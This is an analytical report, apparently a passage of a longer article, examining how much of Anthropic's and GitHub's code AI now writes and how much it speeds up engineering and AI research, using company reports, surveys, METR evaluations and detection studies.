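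"Contributions" could mean lines of code, as in the June report, or separate changes of any length. If Claude makes nine changes of 500 lines each and a person makes one of 50 lines, Claude has made 90 percent of the changes and written about 99 percent of the lines.

### When Claude reached 90 percent

| Period | Code covered | AI share | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Cherny's own code | 100 percent | Cherny, in Nolan |
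| January 2026 | Claude Code | About 90 percent | Spokesperson, in Nolan |
| January 2026 | The whole company | 70 to 90 percent | Spokesperson, in Nolan |
| Early 2026 | Most of the company's products | "Effectively 100%" | Krieger |
| May 2026 | Lines merged across the company | More than 80 percent | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | All the company's code, with scripts and experiments | 90 percent or more | Anthropic's leaders, in Anthropic |
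| June 2026 | Claude Code | 100 percent | Cherny, in Lichtenberg |
| September 2026 | Contributions to the company's code | More than 90 percent | Prospectus, in Europa Press |

None of these figures shows that Claude was writing 90 percent of Anthropic's merged code by September 10, 2025, and the spokesperson's range from January suggests that it was not.

Anthropic's count for May 2026 was probably between 80 and 90 percent. "More than 80 percent" could also describe a count of 95 percent, in which case Claude could have passed 90 percent months earlier. But in the footnote, Anthropic explained why its count was lower than its leaders' 90 percent, and it would have had no reason to do so if the count had also been above 90.

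If the September figure uses the same measure, the count passed 90 percent between May and September 2026. That is 14 to 18 months after Amodei made the forecast, which allowed three to six months, and at or just after the end of Greenblatt's expected range, which ran to June 2026. After correcting for the gaps in attribution and the automatically generated files, the true date could be several months earlier, perhaps in the winter of 2025 to 2026. It could be as early as September 2025 only if the company was greatly undercounting Claude's work and the share then hardly rose for months while the models improved quickly.

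Amodei's more tentative prediction was that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 10, 2026. By then, it was doing so for Cherny and some of his colleagues, and perhaps for most of the product teams, but not for the company as a whole. AI's share of merged code, by Anthropic's own count, was probably still below 90 percent two months later.

### How much more code each engineer merges

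The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so 2024 is a fair baseline. Output began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

Europa Press reported that the prospectus puts the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. If this multiple measures the same thing as the earlier figure of 8, output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, which means doubling about every five weeks. From the start of 2025 to the middle of the second quarter of 2026, it had doubled about every five and a half months.

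The two measures look similar, since both give code per engineer per day and use 2024 as the baseline. The prospectus refers to code that engineers "contributed", while the June report mostly refers to merged code. But the description of the report's chart also uses "contributed", so Anthropic may treat the two words as equivalent.

The June figure describes "the typical engineer", which suggests a median, the engineer in the middle when all are ranked by output. The prospectus gives an average, which a few people with enormous output can pull up. If nine out of ten engineers merge 8 times the 2024 average and the tenth, who runs a huge number of agents, merges 378 times that average, the median is 8 and the average is 45. Anthropic could then have published both numbers for the same team in the same week. The June report doesn't settle whether its figure is a median, because Anthropic says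 in the introduction that engineers "on average" ship 8 times as much code. The introduction also compares this with 2021 to 2025 instead of 2024. Since output was already rising in 2025, the two baselines can't give exactly the same multiple, though rounding might hide the difference.

Much of the growth could still be real. At the June event where Cherny spoke, he said that he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days he ran thousands or tens of thousands. He also said that in most Claude Code sessions, another copy of Claude was giving the instructions. Anthropic had also just released a feature that lets many agents work in parallel on large jobs, such as moving an entire codebase to another programming language. Lichtenberg writes that the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, used the feature to rewrite it in a different language in six days.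 Cherny claimed that a team of people would have needed about a year.

A rewrite like this is useful, but it shows why lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Every line of the new version counts as output, even though the program does roughly what it did before. One such project could also raise a company's average for a quarter without changing how most of its engineers work.

The amount of code has also increased greatly outside Anthropic. In another footnote, Anthropic cites figures from GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software projects. GitHub recorded about 1 billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

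A 45-fold increase in code merged per engineer also means that people must be reading most of the code much less closely than before, if they read it at all. If people read all new code before merging it, the average engineer would have to review as many lines as the average engineer merges. Someone who spent four hours a week on review in 2024 would now need 180 hours, which is more than there are in a week. This is consistent with Cherny's account that teams of Claude instances review the changes at Anthropic and a person still gives the final approval.

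Neither multiple is an estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality, and its research staff put their own gain at about half that. The 45-fold figure is presumably even further off, since a 45-fold speed-up would mean Anthropic now does in eight days what used to take it a year.

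### What the shares and the output imply together

The figures for output can be used to check the figures for the AI share. Let m be the amount of code per engineer as a multiple of the 2024 level, and let s be the AI share. The amount that people write by hand, also as a multiple of all the code per engineer in 2024, is then

(1 − s) × m.

This treats all of the 2024 code as handwritten, which is close enough for a rough check because Claude wrote only a few percent of it.

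For the second quarter of 2026, a share of 80 percent and a multiple of 8 give 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so engineers would have been writing 60 percent more code by hand than in 2024. For the third quarter, a share of 90 percent and a multiple of 45 give 0.1 × 45 = 4.5, so they would have been writing 4.5 times as much by hand as before they had coding agents, and nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter.

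This is very hard to believe. Several of the company's engineers say they have stopped writing code altogether, and the rest are supposed to spend their time directing agents and checking the agents' work. It would be strange if handwritten code had increased at all.

For handwritten output to be no higher than a fraction h of its 2024 level, the AI share s must be at least 1 − h/m.

| Handwritten code per engineer, compared with 2024 | AI share needed at 8 times the output | AI share needed at 45 times the output |
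|---|---|---|
| The same | 87.5 percent | 97.8 percent |
| Half | 93.8 percent | 98.9 percent |
| A tenth | 98.8 percent | 99.8 percent |

Even if engineers still typed as much code as they did in 2024, Claude's share would be at least 87.5 percent in the second quarter and about 97.8 percent in the third. If they typed half as much, which seems a modest assumption given their tools, Claude's share would be about 94 percent in the second quarter.

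The published shares and multiples are compatible, because "more than 80 percent" and "more than 90 percent" allow for any higher number. The simplest explanation for the third quarter is that the true share was far above 90 percent and the company chose a round number it could easily defend. That explanation fits the second quarter less well, because the measured share was probably below 90 percent. Much of the code not attributed to Claude that quarter was probably automatically generated, or was Claude's work that the system had missed. Both would tend to grow with Claude's output, so they could remain a sizable part of the total even as people wrote less. If "contributions" means separate changes, that could also explain some of the gap in September.

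The calculation depends on the two multiples, and the 45 is less certain than the 8. Even if a few engineers running thousands of agents account for most of the 45-fold increase, the average is the right number to use with a company-wide share, because both include all the code. But if the prospectus counts kinds of code that the 2024 baseline leaves out, the real multiple is smaller than 45. At 15 times the 2024 level, for example, the share needed to keep handwritten output flat falls to 93.3 percent. The 8 may be too low for this purpose if it is a median, in which case the true share in the second quarter was even higher.

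If the 45 is about right, Claude was probably writing at least 98 percent of the code that people and AI wrote for Anthropic's codebase in the summer of 2026, which most people would call "essentially all". Amodei's twelve-month claim would then have come true within his own company about four to six months after the March 10, 2026 deadline, a shorter delay than the official shares suggest.

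## What staff surveys and work records show about automation at Anthropic

By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, but this doesn't mean it had automated engineering, which also includes specifications, design, review, meetings and keeping systems running. If an engineer spends 40 percent of the week writing code and AI makes that part instant, the same job still takes 60 percent of the old week, so it goes at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

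The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of k, the whole job speeds up by

1/((1 − p) + p/k).

However large k is, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). If instructing the AI and checking its work take up a tenth of the engineer's old week, the job takes 70 percent of that week and the speed-up falls to about 1.4.

Cheap code can also be worth less, because engineers use AI for charts and tests that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

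### What staff said about their own productivity

In August 2025, a few weeks before Amodei's six-month forecast period ended, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* and interviewed 53 of them in depth. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. About one in seven thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity. They recalled using Claude in 28 percent of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20 percent.

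More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. In interviews, people said they handed over tasks that were self-contained, boring or easy to check, and kept design decisions and anything that required taste or knowledge of the organization. Most used Claude constantly but supervised it closely.

The survey gave only rough measurements. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands 20 points wide, so the averages depend on the number the company assigned to each band. It did not define "fully delegate", so some people may have included work that needed a quick check while others did not. The first question asked for the respondent's name, so staff were not anonymous when they told their employer how useful its main product was.

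Staff estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. If Claude was involved in 59 percent of their work, that is about 16 percent of the total. Someone who produces 1.5 times as much as before, with 16 percent of it new work of this kind, produces only about 1.26 times as much of what they would have done anyway. Some people also lost time cleaning up Claude's code or trying to work out code they hadn't written.

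Anthropic noted that the 50 percent figure roughly agreed with a 67 percent rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. These company records are useful support, but the count also includes changes that nobody would have bothered to make before.

Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing around 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should have excluded most of the work they took on because they had AI. Models had improved a great deal since August, which probably explains much of the jump from 1.5 in August to 4. The groups also differed, because the August survey included product engineers.

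Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4. Many respondents may not have considered the question's subtleties, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The question is also hard to answer because it asks people to imagine doing their current work without tools they have used every day for a year.

METR had raised the same problem with survey evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The review added that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully. A company therefore can't conclude that little has changed just because its staff still have plenty to do.

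### Why Amodei's estimate was so much lower

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with maybe 5 percent six months earlier. Anthropic staff gave higher estimates of the gain, at 50 percent in August 2025 and 300 percent among research staff in March 2026.

Amodei gave the low figures when Patel asked why, if coding models help so much, the company with the best one doesn't pull away from its rivals. He replied that a 5 percent gain had been too small to matter, and that the effect was only now becoming one of several factors that mattered. He had just called the tools' benefit within Anthropic "really unambiguous", so he wasn't playing them down in general.

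He didn't define "total factor speed up", but he seems to have meant how much faster the whole company makes progress. In the surveys, staff reported on their own output. A company's progress also depends on things that staff can't speed up by writing less code by hand, such as training runs that last for weeks and experiments that have to wait for available chips.

Amdahl's law gives a rough test of whether both sets of figures could be right. If staff work 4 times as fast and the company speeds up by 15 to 20 percent, then between 17 and 22 percent of the company's pace depends on how fast its staff work. The figures for August 2025, 1.5 times and 5 percent, put that share at about 14 percent. These shares are fairly consistent, but they seem low for a company that competes so hard for researchers. If staff were actually working twice as fast in early 2026, the share would be 26 to 33 percent,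 which is easier to believe. The poll may also have covered a stronger model than the ones Amodei had in mind.

Later estimates of the company-wide effect are much higher. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under a 2x speedup. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2x.

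METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

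METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen to 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.7.

| Period | What the figure measures | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Staff members' own productivity | 1.5 times | 132 engineers and researchers, in Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Total speed-up | About 1.05 times | Amodei, in Patel |
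| February 2026 | Total speed-up | 1.15 to 1.2 times | Amodei, in Patel |
| March 2026 | Staff members' own output, on work they would have done anyway | About 4 times | Median of 130 research staff, in Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Speed of the company's research | Just under 2 times | Anthropic's private report, in Brinsa |
| August to October 2026 | Rate at which models improve, from all causes | About 2 times | METR, in Bot Mutiny |

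METR's estimate relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than most of a senior engineer's work.

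METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The evaluators saw that evidence themselves and took no payment from Anthropic. Their estimate of how much faster Anthropic is moving is the best available, and it is far below the 8-fold and 45-fold increases in code per engineer.

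### Open-ended tasks and research decisions

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted its staff's Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial to open-ended, and had another copy of Claude judge whether each session succeeded. A session was a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026.

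In one of these cases, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimated it would normally have taken two or three days.

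The success rate could exaggerate how well Claude works. Engineers too busy to check a result won't correct it, so the rate can rise simply because people are supervising less. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, and a Claude judge may miss the kinds of mistakes Claude makes.

A session is also shorter than a project. If a project needs five open-ended sessions in a row, and each has an independent 76 percent chance of success, Claude would finish all five without correction about 25 percent of the time. At the earlier success rate of 26 percent, it would have done so about once in 800 attempts. This is a large improvement, but someone would still have to step in on most projects of that length.

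Much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try next, which is different from solving a problem. To test how well Claude makes these decisions, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended questions with Claude. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. It preferred the proposals of Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

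These results do not show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledged this and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's move only about 20 percent of the time.

If the rates of 64 and 20 percent apply to weak and strong moments in general, about two-thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be weak for a model to win half of them. A researcher who made weak decisions that often would get very little done. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same 129 moments, and it suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, though from a lower level than "64 percent" implies.

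### The R&D Automation Index

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's attempt in September 2026 to measure automation across all its AI research and development. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At the levels between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, which seems to be the level where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

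*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Anthropic organized them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most specific categories of task. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of AI contribution.

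In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

If the 26 percent corresponds to a quarter of people's time, and the work Claude leads now takes them no time, this alone would make Anthropic's staff about 1.35 times as fast. To double their overall speed, they would have to do the remaining 74 percent about 1.5 times as fast. That seems plausible, since much of that work involves close collaboration with Claude.

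The index is much more informative than a share of code because it includes tasks other than programming and distinguishes leading a task from helping with it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) called for this kind of measure in March, arguing that benchmark scores may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. But Claude is rating its own contribution and may interpret the records generously. The records also miss some work, such as a lunch conversation in which two researchers decide to abandon an approach. People probably do more of this unrecorded work than AI does, so the index may understate their share.

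*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, had described the evidence on this subject as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The index is also a voluntary release. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor it from inside the company, which would help if they can choose their own sample of tasks and have people rate some of them.

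### Six agent hours for every staff hour

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organization the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). These ratios exclude agents that run without anyone directing them.

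An hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of a person's. If the two were equal, Anthropic would get seven times as much work per employee, but every estimate of the company's overall speed-up is far lower.

Much of the difference is due to the limits of human attention. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the agent spends about 80 percent of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that people in engineering and research would need 424 hours, at 250 words a minute, to read the more than six million words their agents write in a 168-hour week. One engineer complained that agents present trivial requests as urgently as emergencies, so people can't easily tell which to deal with first.

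Employees have responded by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". They write specifications for groups of agents, build tools to monitor them, and set up agents to review or sort other agents' output. Treating AI-written code as free ignores the time this work takes. Managing agents took up about 22 percent of employees' time, more than twice the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

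Attention may be the tightest limit only for now. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Better models need less checking, and agents can do some of what remains.

Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. However, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have done so just as they started a project that needed a lot of new code. The study also offers some evidence that the extra code isn't simply bad. According to the Korean summary, engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than code people had written, though useless code can also survive if nobody removes it.

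Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the junior share of Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent, and the junior share of all its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. The number of junior hires fell by less than these percentages suggest, because the company tripled in size and was hiring more technical people overall. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study.

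Judging by the managers' answers, AI is a likely cause, but probably not the only one. A famous, fast-growing company can attract experienced people who would have turned down a small startup. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, which is reasonable because Anthropic published it shortly before an expected stock market listing.

Managers' hiring criteria are more revealing than the number of juniors they hire. Wilmers and colleagues found that managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and the ability to implement a plan. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar explanation in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". If a company's AI could supply that judgment, the company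 would have no reason to look for more of it in the people it hires.

### Testing the claim about the whole job

In January 2026, Amodei suggested that AI might be doing most or all of a software engineer's job, end to end, within six to twelve months (July 2026 to January 2027). Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, according to the index, which is the closest thing to a test of his suggestion. On that measure, it was not yet doing most of the work. But the index covers research as well as engineering, and Claude probably leads a larger share of the engineering.

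The prediction of "most" could still come true by the deadline. A straight line through the figures for February and August reaches 50 percent in about February 2027, just after the deadline. If automation follows an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technology often does, it would pass 50 percent by about October 2026. Two data points aren't enough to tell which path automation is following, but they make it much more likely that the prediction will come true shortly before or after the deadline than several years late.

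AI looks very unlikely to be doing "all" of the work by January 2027. In August, none of the measured work was fully autonomous, and people were still choosing the goals and settling the questions that agents couldn't. Hochstein infers from the hiring pattern that Anthropic trusts agents with the well-defined tasks it used to give junior engineers, but not yet with work that requires the judgment and independence it expects of senior ones.

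Growth in technical hiring is weaker evidence against the claim, because Amodei has said that engineers could move to new, higher-level tasks once AI had taken over all their old ones. Directing agents might be one of these new tasks. But when Anthropic's engineers direct agents, much of their work is deciding what to build and whether the result is good enough, which engineers did long before they had agents.

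## How much code AI writes, and how much it helps, outside Anthropic

Researchers can use Anthropic's records to test only the narrowest reading of the code forecast. To test broader readings, they have to find AI-written code in the work of millions of programmers, few of whom record which lines they wrote themselves.

### Detecting AI in public code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI was writing 29 percent of Python functions (blocks of code that each do one job) in the United States by the end of 2024, shortly before Amodei made the forecast. They analyzed more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. The US share had been around 5 percent in 2022, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

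To train their classifier, the researchers mostly used functions from 2018, before AI could write useful code. They had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. This produced pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by AI, and they trained a neural network to tell the two kinds apart. On functions it had not seen, the classifier scored 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing. This means that, given one function of each kind, it would rate the AI's as more likely to be AI-written about 96 percent of the time.

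The United States had the highest AI share of the six countries in the 2025 preprint. The estimates for the others were about 24 percent in Germany, 23 in France, 22 in India, 15 in Russia and 12 in China. People in the United States were still writing 71 percent of these functions a few months before the forecast. For AI to reach 90 percent by September 2025, that figure would have had to fall to 10 percent.

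Daniotti and colleagues also estimated that AI had raised developers' code contributions by 3.6 percent. If the AI-written functions had all been extra code, output would have risen by about 41 percent (1/0.71 ≈ 1.41). The comparison is loose because contributions and functions are different units. Still, AI seems mostly to have written code that people would otherwise have written themselves, without freeing them to produce much more. Only experienced developers benefited, although less experienced ones used AI for more of their code.

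The 29 percent covers only public code in one language, and the classifier may be less accurate on real code than on its test. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the work of coding agents in 1,226 established projects after removing the agents' signatures. Their detector scored 0.716 using only the changes to the code, and most of what it could detect came from the agents' long commit messages. Some of the commits they labeled as human were probably AI-written, which would make any detector look worse than it is. Still, a classifier can't yet reliably measure the AI share of code in 2026.

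### Counting agents' signatures

Many coding agents label their commits, for example with a line that names Claude as a co-author, so a simpler method is to count the labels. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) gives counts for two weeks that happen to fall just after Amodei's deadlines. In the week of September 29, 2025, Claude Code accounted for 180,000 of the 27.7 million public commits on GitHub, or 0.7 percent. In the week of March 16, 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5 percent, and all AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5 percent.

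These shares are certainly too low, because much AI-written code carries no signature. The growth in total commits gives a rough idea of how much AI work they could be missing. Weekly public commits rose by 30 million in those six months, and signed AI work accounts for less than a tenth of the increase. If AI made all of the extra commits, its share in March 2026 would have been about 52 percent, plus whatever unsigned share it already had in September. For AI's share to reach 90 percent, people would also have had to cut their own commits from nearly 28 million a week to under 6 million, and it is hard to see why they would have.

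Established projects have changed more slowly. Nesbitt's *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. The share of commits that declared any AI involvement rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. Most of the rise came in February and March, after which the share hardly changed. Fewer than one in five active repositories had even one such commit during the year. Horikawa and colleagues found a similar share of commits in their projects, about 6 percent between June 2025 and August 2026.

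The share is higher and still rising in the public repositories of AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations. Pull requests with traces of AI accounted for 2.7 percent of merged lines in the last quarter of 2025, 11.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 20.6 percent in the second. This is one of the few outside measurements in lines of merged code, the unit Anthropic used in its June report.

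Coding agents are much more common in new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that they are already ubiquitous in its sample of newly created projects, and that they built a large proportion of those projects almost entirely. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of agents in an estimated 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 projects of all ages in February 2026. That estimate counts any project with at least one trace, so it doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote.

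The highest figure for code in general comes from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, calls starting with an agent's draft the default way of writing software on the platform, which is premature if people still start more than half of the pull requests.

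GitHub's count is probably the best evidence about professional code, because it seems to include private repositories, where companies keep most of their work. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks only public pull requests, found an agent's mark on about 2 million a week in October, or roughly 9 million a month. GitHub counted 110 million in September, far too many to be public work alone. The two shares are closer. Amplifying found an agent's mark on 32.5 percent of the public pull requests it sampled in late September.

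The rest of GitHub's pull requests may also contain a lot of AI-written code. September's 110 million was about six times March's number, which implies that pull requests not begun by agents rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million in six months. People are unlikely to have nearly doubled their output by hand. Some of the increase may come from older bots, such as those that update dependencies, but some is presumably AI work that GitHub didn't recognize.

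### What the counts miss

Each coding agent leaves different traces, so a count that looks for only one kind can miss most of an agent's work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account, the method most such studies rely on, would have found 28,154, about a thirtieth as many. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, is visible mainly through pull requests, with 814,522 in another dataset but only 843 recognizable commits.

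Developers can also turn signatures off, and some tools don't sign by default. Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one, which can erase the signature. Bodkin and colleagues found that regular contributors to AI projects who never showed a trace of AI still submitted 2.3 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Some of them were probably using AI undetected.

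Even people who examine a change closely may disagree about who wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only autocompleted some of it. The pull request had no AI signature, so a count based on signatures would treat all of it as human work.

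Code that AI drafts and people edit is hard to classify as well as detect. Suppose an agent drafts 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 40 of them before merging. The whole change would be attributed to the agent in a count by pull request, but perhaps only 60 lines in a count by line. If the engineer squashes the commits, none of it may be attributed to the agent. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which people changed 45 percent of the Claude Code pull requests that were eventually merged. Amodei didn't say whether a line that AI drafted and a person corrected would count as AI-written.

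Most of the studies also leave out private code, which makes up about 82 percent of the source code on GitHub, according to Heise's *GitHub: "Generative AI is now the standard"*. If new code is split the same way, AI would have had to write at least 44 percent of the public code to reach 90 percent of all new code on the platform, even if it wrote all of the private code. Public data can therefore make a high overall share look implausible, but they aren't enough to determine it.

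### Trials of the speed-up

None of these counts measures how much AI helps. The best-known attempt to measure that directly is METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025 and was under way when Amodei made his forecast. Fortune reported that the 16 participants were experienced software developers. They listed real tasks from the open-source projects they worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. This meant the tasks in the two groups should have been about equally hard on average, so any difference in time could be attributed to AI.

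The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use it. The uncertainty was wide, from 2 to 39 percent longer, but the developers clearly overestimated how much AI helped, and it probably slowed them down. Robbes and colleagues note that the developers accepted only 44 percent of the code AI generated, and used the tools interactively instead of leaving an agent to work alone.

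The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models and the way people use them have changed so much. It is still important evidence that developers can misjudge their own speed by a large margin.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, equivalent to working about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a small slowdown, and METR considered the results unreliable as a measure of the true effect.

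The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, even though METR offered them $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose. (It had paid $150 in the first trial, and the lower rate probably also affected who joined.) Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

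Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and that AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours each and the other three to 1 hour each. If the developer submits all ten to the trial, the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34 percent. If the developer holds back the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. People who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took. METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year before.

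METR ran the follow-up trial with more than three times as many developers as before, but couldn't trust the result. Some of the press reported that the trial didn't take place. VibecodedThis wrote in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that it "never happened", and The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* said that METR could not repeat the study.

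In a different kind of trial in 2026, Shen and Tamkin tested people who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that the trial found no significant gain in efficiency on average, and that AI impaired the learners' understanding of the code and their ability to debug it. Learning a library is a small part of most programmers' work, so this result is weak evidence about the speed-up in general. It is more relevant to whether people will be able to review what agents write.

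### What developers and companies report

After the second trial, METR surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026, according to VibecodedThis. These estimates have the weakness that METR's first trial exposed, but they can include work that people would not have attempted without AI, which comparing times on fixed tasks misses.

Records of work at companies suggest a smaller net gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data that the software company Faros had collected on 22,000 developers by May 2026. Individual developers were getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. If a developer reports saving an hour but a reviewer spends an extra half-hour, the company saves only half an hour.

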